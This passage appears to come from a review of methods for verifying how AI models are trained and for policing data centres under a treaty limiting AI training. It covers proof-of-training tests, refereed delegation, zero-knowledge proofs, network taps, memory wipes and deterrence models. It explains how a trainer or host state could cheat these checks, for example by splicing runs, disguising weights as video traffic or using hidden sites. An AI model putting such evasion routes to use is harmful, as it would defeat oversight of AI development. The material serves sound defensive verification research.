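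The protocol first takes away Alice's choice of starting weights and data order. She hashes every example in her dataset, then hashes those hashes together with a short number she picks to get a seed. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If she later changes a single example in the dataset she declares, the whole order changes and no longer fits her checkpoints. She also can't design examples to push the weights in a convenient direction, because she has to fix the examples before she knows what the weights will be when the model trains on them.

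Bob can then test the model for memorization of its training data. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The advantage should therefore peak at the first checkpoint after the segment containing that text. Bob can look for the peak by running the checkpoints on a sample of the data, which takes much less computation than repeating the training.

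Bob can use the same test to put an upper limit on how much data Alice skipped. He measures how much the model improved on each example during the segment, relative to its average improvement on text held out of training. He then finds the score that only the worst tenth of the held-out text falls below. Examples that Alice skipped should behave like held-out text, so about a tenth of them should also fall below that score. If only 2% of the examples she claims to have used fall below it, she can have skipped at most about a fifth of them.

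Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of cheating on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, saved at 18 points during training:

| What the cheater does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Hides the jump by blending the two models | No memory of the data that the blended checkpoints should have just seen |
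| Adds undeclared data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which a rerun confirms |
| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | Too many examples that look like held-out text |

With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the computing cost of training, not counting any reruns.

The memory test can't find undeclared data, because Bob doesn't know what to test for. If Alice adds a lot of data to a few segments, Bob can detect it from the unusual change in the weights. If she adds it throughout the run, he will probably find some by rerunning a few random segments. But both checks can miss a modest amount added to a few segments. Alice could also skip some declared data to make room for the undeclared data, which keeps the weight change normal. Choi and colleagues therefore don't claim to detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, and they describe the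 tests as a starting point that others should try to break.

Their way of fixing the data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning. The model generates much of its own data during training, so Alice can't commit to that data in advance. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning has become a much more important part of training since 2023.

### Making reruns match exactly

Bob needs a tolerance only because of rounding. Each training step starts from weights that contain the rounding errors of all earlier steps, so two honest runs gradually drift apart. If reruns matched to the last digit, he could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes.

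*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that makes different kinds of chips add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, take less than 30% longer, and training a Llama model with about a billion weights on an Nvidia A100 takes around 60% longer.

Exact repetition slows training less if everyone uses the same hardware. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. Larger models are harder to repeat exactly because developers often split each layer across several chips, which must constantly combine their results. With current software, making those exchanges repeatable reduces communication speed by 64–89%.

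Exact matching removes the tolerance that forgers exploited, but chips occasionally make unnoticed errors, and with zero tolerance, such an error looks the same as cheating. Exact matching also doesn't show that a record belongs to the right run, so Bob still needs snapshots or commitments made during training.

### Two trainers and a referee

If reruns match exactly, Bob can also use two trainers to check each other. This is called refereed delegation, and the dispute procedure that Arun and colleagues built for it is called Verde. It resembles the way two AI providers can settle a disagreement about a single answer. Bob gives the same training job to Alice and Carol. If their final models have the same hash, he accepts the result. If not, he acts as referee:

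1. Both send him the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and he finds the first one that differs. In a run with 8,000 steps, this narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. They rerun those 400 steps and send 20 more closely spaced hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. Doing this once more leaves a single step.
3. Each step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Both send a hash for every operation, covering its inputs and outputs, and Bob finds the first one that differs.
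4. He carries out that operation himself and sees who got it wrong.

The hash of each checkpoint is the root of a Merkle tree built from the hashes in step 3, so neither trainer can switch to a different list of operations during the dispute.

During a dispute, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the run with 20 checkpoints per round and about 1% with 100. But for a model with 8 billion weights, using 100 checkpoints increases the storage needed from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Bob's single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

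When Bob reruns random segments, he doesn't need anyone else to be honest, but he will probably miss a small alteration. With Verde, he is certain to find even one wrong multiplication, as long as Alice or Carol is honest. If they both report the same false result, he accepts it because there is no dispute. If they cheat in different ways, he catches one of them and accepts the other's wrong model.

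Using a second trainer also at least doubles the cost. This can make sense for a customer who rents computing power from strangers, the market that Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has in mind. It seems much less suitable for a treaty, because an AI company would have to give its data and methods to someone able to repeat the whole run.

### Proving training without revealing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, Alice wouldn't need a second trainer or have to share her data, but the existing systems are still very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected their reported costs:

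| What the proof covers | Number of weights | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| One fine-tuning step, in a newer system | Not reported | 17–31 seconds on two to four GPUs |
| One example in a training step that follows a privacy rule | Up to 11 million | 0.3–8.5 seconds |
| A finished model's score on inputs the auditor chooses | 1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds |

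The times come from different hardware and test conditions, so they are only roughly comparable. The first row describes VeriLoRA, which proves a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each proof still takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take a single GPU almost a month. The method in the last row needs much less computation because the amount doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but it shows only how well the finished model performs, not how Alice trained it.

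Training a large model from scratch is much further out of reach. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving it would multiply the cost by about 500,000. They propose to avoid most of this by proving only randomly chosen parts:

1. Before training, Alice publishes commitments to her dataset, starting weights and training procedure.
2. During training, her chips compute Merkle roots for the main intermediate results in every layer, and she publishes them at every step.
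3. Devices that the auditor trusts record hashes of the traffic between her machines. Without them, she could invent a consistent record for a run that never took place.
4. Once a stretch of the record is final, the auditor picks a step, one of its results and some random entries in that result.
5. Alice reruns the step from saved weights and gives a zero-knowledge proof that those entries are correct and match her commitments.

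If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, an auditor who checks 4,605 of them has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the error. If just one entry in 10 million is wrong, the same check finds it only about once in 2,000 attempts. The auditor can also miss errors in steps they never pick, so they can be nearly certain of catching widespread errors only in the results they check, not across the whole training run.

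Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model like the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Most of that comes from the slowdown caused by making the computation exactly repeatable, and producing the proofs would add a fraction of a percent. They measured the slowdown only on the much smaller 7-billion-weight model, and nobody has yet run the complete system, so the 2–10% figure is more a target than a measured result.

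They think a proof of concept could be ready in about three years, but list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how to change each weight, for a model with at least a million weights. They say nobody has demonstrated one, but they also describe VeriLoRA as proving this part of fine-tuning for models with billions of weights. They may mean a proof that reproduces the chip's own rounding, which VeriLoRA doesn't do because it first converts the calculation to whole-number arithmetic. They warn that the design will need rethinking if this problem can't be solved.

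The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest models are now of the last kind, so even a successful first version would cover only part of how companies train their best models.

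## Policing data centres under an agreement to limit AI training

Checking how a company trained a model is hard, so two rival states might prefer a simpler rule. For the next few years, their data centres could run existing models but not train new ones. Each state would be the host at its own data centres and the inspector at the other's. The inspector wouldn't need training records like those in Shavit's proposal, but it would have to check that no training was happening. This would be difficult because the same chips can both run and train models, and the host doesn't want to reveal its models or its customers' questions.

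Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. This falls far short of an agreement to stop training or to admit each other's inspectors.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published the AI 2027 scenario, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for a much more ambitious agreement. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The methods for policing data centres include recording their traffic, rerunning some of their work, limiting the connections between servers and wiping their memory.

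### Recording the traffic and rerunning samples

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a network tap on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. A tap copies the traffic on a cable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, fits the taps into a complete inspection system, which works roughly like this:

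1. The taps hash all the traffic and send the signed hashes to the inspector. The host keeps the traffic itself.
2. The host lists which hashes belong to which task. For example, one stretch of traffic may contain a customer's question and another the model's answer.
3. The inspector picks some of the tasks at random.
4. The host loads the recorded traffic for those tasks into a replay server, which has no outside connection.
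5. The server checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the tasks and compares the results. It tells the inspector only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether everything matched.

Suppose the host secretly trains a new model and tries to send it to another site by labelling the outgoing traffic as answers from an approved model. If the inspector picks that traffic, the replay server runs the approved model on the recorded questions and gets ordinary text, which doesn't match what was sent. The host runs the same risk if it uses the new model to answer customers' questions. Taps at the edge of the data centre therefore make it risky to get anything useful out, though they don't detect the training itself.

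The rerun has to reproduce honest answers despite the rounding differences between runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that this is possible on Nvidia hardware without slowing it down, as long as the software avoids one class of operations and the host records certain details, such as how many requests the chips were processing together. But the match depends on every part of the software, so an update to any part could break it.

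*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a test that tolerates some differences. The inspector measures how well an approved computation predicts each token of the recorded answer. Any information the computation doesn't predict could be part of a hidden message. If that information is at most 0.1 bits per token and the data centre produces a billion tokens a day, the host can smuggle out at most 12.5 megabytes a day. Smuggling out a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 220 years.

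The taps seem affordable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Traffic between the servers inside is much heavier, so taps there would probably have to record random samples, at an estimated 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost. But MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. A hidden radio transmitter would bypass them, so the inspector also needs sensors and guards around the building.

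### How many illicit tasks get through

Suppose the replay server has 1% of the data centre's computing power. It belongs to the inspector and has to run software written for the host's chips, so each task takes ten times as much computing as it did originally. The server can then rerun

0.01 / 10 = 0.001

of the work, or one task in 1,000. If the inspector picks tasks at random, the host can expect to run about 1,000 illicit tasks by the time the inspector finds one.

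| Illicit tasks | Chance that the inspector finds none of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

A host that wants to stay hidden with 90% confidence therefore has to stop at about 100. The system overview relies on this caution and assumes that the host is a covert adversary. The host could first practise on a copy of the inspection system, but every attempt would still have to get past all the layers of the real one.

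*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* gives a much smaller figure for the computing required, tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the data centre is. The figure is this small because it assumes a host that misreports a *percentage* of its work. As with altered training segments, about 300 random checks will probably catch a host that misreports 1% of its tasks, even out of a billion. But 1% of a billion is ten million tasks. To limit the *number* of illicit tasks to about 1,000, the inspector has to rerun a fixed share of the work, so the replay server has to grow with the data centre.

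### How much training fits into a thousand tasks?

If the host could declare a month's work by the whole data centre as one task, it might need only one illicit task to train a model. The treaty therefore has to limit the size of each task. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* suggests how to do this without making the host reveal what its programs do. It argues that inference naturally splits into small, separate pieces, whereas training a leading model can't be split this way.

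Roughly speaking, the host freezes its model and software and commits to them. It then has to divide the data centre's traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

- Each input is below a certain size.
- Each output is below a certain size.
- Computing the output from the input and the frozen model takes no more than a certain amount of computing.

Answering a question easily meets these conditions, even if the question comes with a long document. A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes, so suppose each input is limited to that size.

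A training run on a trillion tokens would need a million inputs of a million tokens each to read its data, and companies now train their leading models on perhaps 30 to 100 times as much. The allowance of 1,000 illicit tasks covers a billion tokens, or 0.1% of the trillion-token run. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as reading it, so if the computing limit is set for inference, the share is closer to 0.03%.

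Training also requires the tasks to build on each other. Each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced, but here every task starts from the same frozen model, so the host would have to send in all the progress so far as part of the input. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model with publicly available weights, the weights and the other numbers that training has to carry forward fill about 10–20 terabytes, which is 5–10 million times the limit. The host could compress the data or send only part of it, but the reduction would have to be enormous.

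Smaller kinds of training might fit within the host's allowance. A billion tokens is enough for many fine-tuning jobs, and some methods train only a small set of added weights. The host might therefore be able to remove a model's safety training, even if it couldn't build a new model from scratch.

The limits must also allow legitimate work. Two megabytes is plenty for text but very little for video, and a model that watches a screen or controls a robot needs a constant stream of images. If the treaty raises the limit for such models, the host can use the extra capacity to send in updated weights disguised as video.

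### Slow connections and empty memory

A second way to limit training is to slow communication between groups of chips. In training, these groups have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, whereas in inference they mostly receive questions and send answers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits affected training and inference differently enough to tell them apart.

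An agreement could limit each rack, a cabinet of closely linked chips, to 10 megabytes of data per second. This may be enough for text, but a full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send, which would make ordinary training extremely slow.

A cheating host would use a method that communicates less. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed their updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 training steps. If that worked equally well with a trillion weights and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for 5 minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its update. Training would be about ten times slower than normal, which is a nuisance but doesn't amount to a ban. (It might not work as well, because Covenant-72B used only about 20 groups of chips, and a large data centre would need thousands.)

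This method depends on each rack building up its own progress between updates. The inspector can disrupt it by having the host wipe every rack's memory from time to time and reload only approved models. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack wiped every six hours can receive at most 216 gigabytes of new information between wipes, about a fifth of a full update.

The host also has to prove that it really wiped the memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes trials of a procedure for this:

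1. The inspector sends a random starting number.
2. The host's machine uses it to calculate a label for every location in its memory. Each label is a hash that depends on earlier labels. The labels fill the memory, so nothing else fits.
3. The inspector asks for the labels at random locations and allows very little time for each answer.

The time limit stops the host from keeping secret data in some locations and recalculating the missing labels when the inspector asks for them. In the trials, the processor could compute about 41 million hashes per second, or 41,000 in the millisecond allowed. The design ensures that recalculating any label the inspector might ask for takes at least 65,536 hashes.

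Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. From later measurements on larger hardware, it estimated that wiping one tray of a GB200, a powerful Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes without the disks. Including the disks could take more than 24 hours. The disk in the trial averaged about 160 megabytes per second, though it could supposedly write 4,000, because it slowed down after the first few seconds.

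One 43-minute wipe every six hours would take up 12% of a rack's time, and a 24-hour wipe is clearly too slow. The obvious remedy is to remove the disks from the racks and load approved models from separate storage. This would also remove the spare memory that disks contain but computers can't normally reach. A host that reprogrammed its disks might be able to hide about 110 terabytes there across a full rack, enough for several complete copies of its training progress. Everything also has to be wiped at the same moment, or the host can move its secret data from one machine to the next.

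### Choosing chips at random

The host might worry that the inspector's taps contain hidden transmitters, and the inspector might worry that the host will replace them with taps that hash false traffic. As with instruments for inspecting warheads, the side that doesn't trust the supplier can randomly choose which devices to dismantle and which to install.

Suppose the inspector supplies 1,000 chips for the taps, and the host picks 100 at random to dismantle and installs the other 900. A single rigged chip has a 90% chance of being installed unexamined, and one may be enough to cause a leak.

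The odds are much better if the host needs only 20 taps. It can install 20 chips at random and dismantle the other 980, which gives it a 98% chance of finding the rigged chip if there is only one. This might be reasonable for simple, cheap chips, but AI processors are too expensive to destroy 980 of them in order to use 20.

The selection must stay secret until the supplier delivers the chips, and neither side would trust the other to make it. They could each commit to a random number, then reveal both numbers and use the sum to pick the chips. As Cleve's theorem suggests, a side that foresees an unwelcome result might refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty should count a refusal as a violation.

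All this assumes that someone who takes a chip apart can recognize a fault, which is doubtful for advanced chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved problem. The system overview avoids relying on such checks. It assumes that each side will distrust any processor it didn't make, even after inspecting it, so several separate devices hash the same traffic and the parties compare the results. To pass off false traffic, the host would have to corrupt the inspector's device as well as its own.

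This design still uses random inspections, but mostly for things that people can check. Inspectors would examine the simple electrical parts, the seals and the sensors, and confirm who made each device. Anyone who tampered with these would not know which ones the inspectors would examine next.

### Keeping secrets during a replay

If the inspector owns the replay server, it can be sure which program the server ran, but the host has to load its models and its customers' messages into a rival's machine. If the host owns the server, its secrets are safer, but the inspector can't tell whether the program was doing inference or training. The inspector can check only the size of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computation, which is why compartmentalization matters.

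*Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three solutions. The host can do the rerun inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector can do it inside one that the host controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof of a few randomly chosen tokens. Even if a proof takes a million times as much computing as the original work, 0.1% of the data centre's computing power would be enough to prove one token in a billion.

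An imperfect enclosure can still protect a large model. If its shielding lets out no more than 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion weights at one byte each would take about 250 years. Compressing them 16-fold would cut this to about 16 years, which is still too long to be useful. The enclosure gives much less protection to a new training method, which might fit into a megabyte of code and would then take just over two hours to leak.

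An article in War on the Rocks argues that even harmless-looking results, such as a series of simple reports on chip use, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are. The inspector could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The article suggests that the host should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on, but says it is conjecture whether such checks can work against another state.

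### Data centres that nobody declared

Sampling can't detect anything at an unlisted site. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the inspector's job into checking the work the host declares and making sure there is no other large-scale work. Undeclared work may be in a secret data centre, or in a known one on chips that the host says are idle.

Power meters can help with the second case, since busy chips use more electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current going into an Nvidia H200. However, a host can make genuine training draw power in almost any pattern by changing the size and order of its calculations, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself. A meter is more convincing as a check on total electricity use.

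Baker and colleagues rely mainly on people to expose secret sites. Running thousands of chips for months requires builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. States could protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. Some of these measures could start almost at once, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most of the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They acknowledge that the human measures are weak too, because their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

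A secret site might not need to be very large. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer could use 95% of its computing power at declared sites to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and the other 5% at hidden sites to update the model. Every task at the declared sites would then be real inference and would pass a replay. To stop this, the inspector would have to look at what the inference was for, or limit how much of its output could leave the declared sites.

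Hidden sites also limit how much is worth spending on checks at declared sites. If 0.1% of a country's computing power escapes monitoring, the country can use it to train at a thousandth of full speed. Once the checks at declared sites slow training a thousandfold, making them stricter achieves little, and the money would be better spent on looking for the hidden 0.1%.

### Three inspections or seven

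Someone has to decide how much undetected cheating is acceptable, however good the statistics are. In the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, described in the War on the Rocks article, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors sometimes had to visit the site, but each visit was also a chance to spy.

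If one of 20 suspicious tremors in a year is a real test and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random, three visits have a 15% chance of finding the test and seven have a 35% chance. This calculation doesn't show whether a 15% chance is enough to deter a government, or whether a 35% chance is worth four more visits by foreign officials. According to the article, the choices of three and seven visits were both political judgments. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

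Data centres would involve a similar choice about the size of the replay server, and another about how to handle false alarms. The system overview expects inspectors to screen millions of tasks a day. If they screen five million, and one honest task in a million fails because of a software error or a cosmic ray, there will be about five false alarms a day. A government that treated every alarm as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but one that dismissed them all could miss real cheating. The overview proposes measuring the normal error rate before the agreement starts, and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that must end by blaming either a fault or a person.

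### When the prize is close

Deterrence also depends on what the other side can still do after it catches a cheat. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it can keep to the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. The paper's main warning is that verification deters cheating less as AGI seems to get nearer, because less time is left to punish a cheat.

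Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to each state, cheating brings an advantage worth 20, and the inspector has a 50% chance of detecting it, after which cooperation ends. With ten years left, a state that cheats expects to lose half of 100, or 50, so it is better off staying honest. With two years left, it expects to lose only 10, so it is better off cheating. In the final year, it would lose only 10 even if detection were certain, so adding more taps cannot deter it.

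RAND recommends preparing penalties that would still matter once AGI exists, by making a state's position then depend on how it behaved before. This would work only if a state that cheated still needed something from the others. Fear of sharing in a catastrophe also gives a state a reason not to cause one, but it doesn't deter a state that simply wants to build AGI first.

The model also suggests that governments need to start by monitoring their own companies, because a government that doesn't know what those companies are doing can't prove to other countries that they are obeying a treaty. RAND therefore recommends introducing chip registers, licences and audits well before any agreement, and even helping a rival that finds them too expensive.

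*AI 2040: Plan A* doesn't claim that any of this is likely. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's authors individually give their scenario a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. He objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. The AI Futures Project anticipates this objection, saying that it wrote a recommendation and not a forecast, and that it thinks the plan is "plausible enough to aim for".
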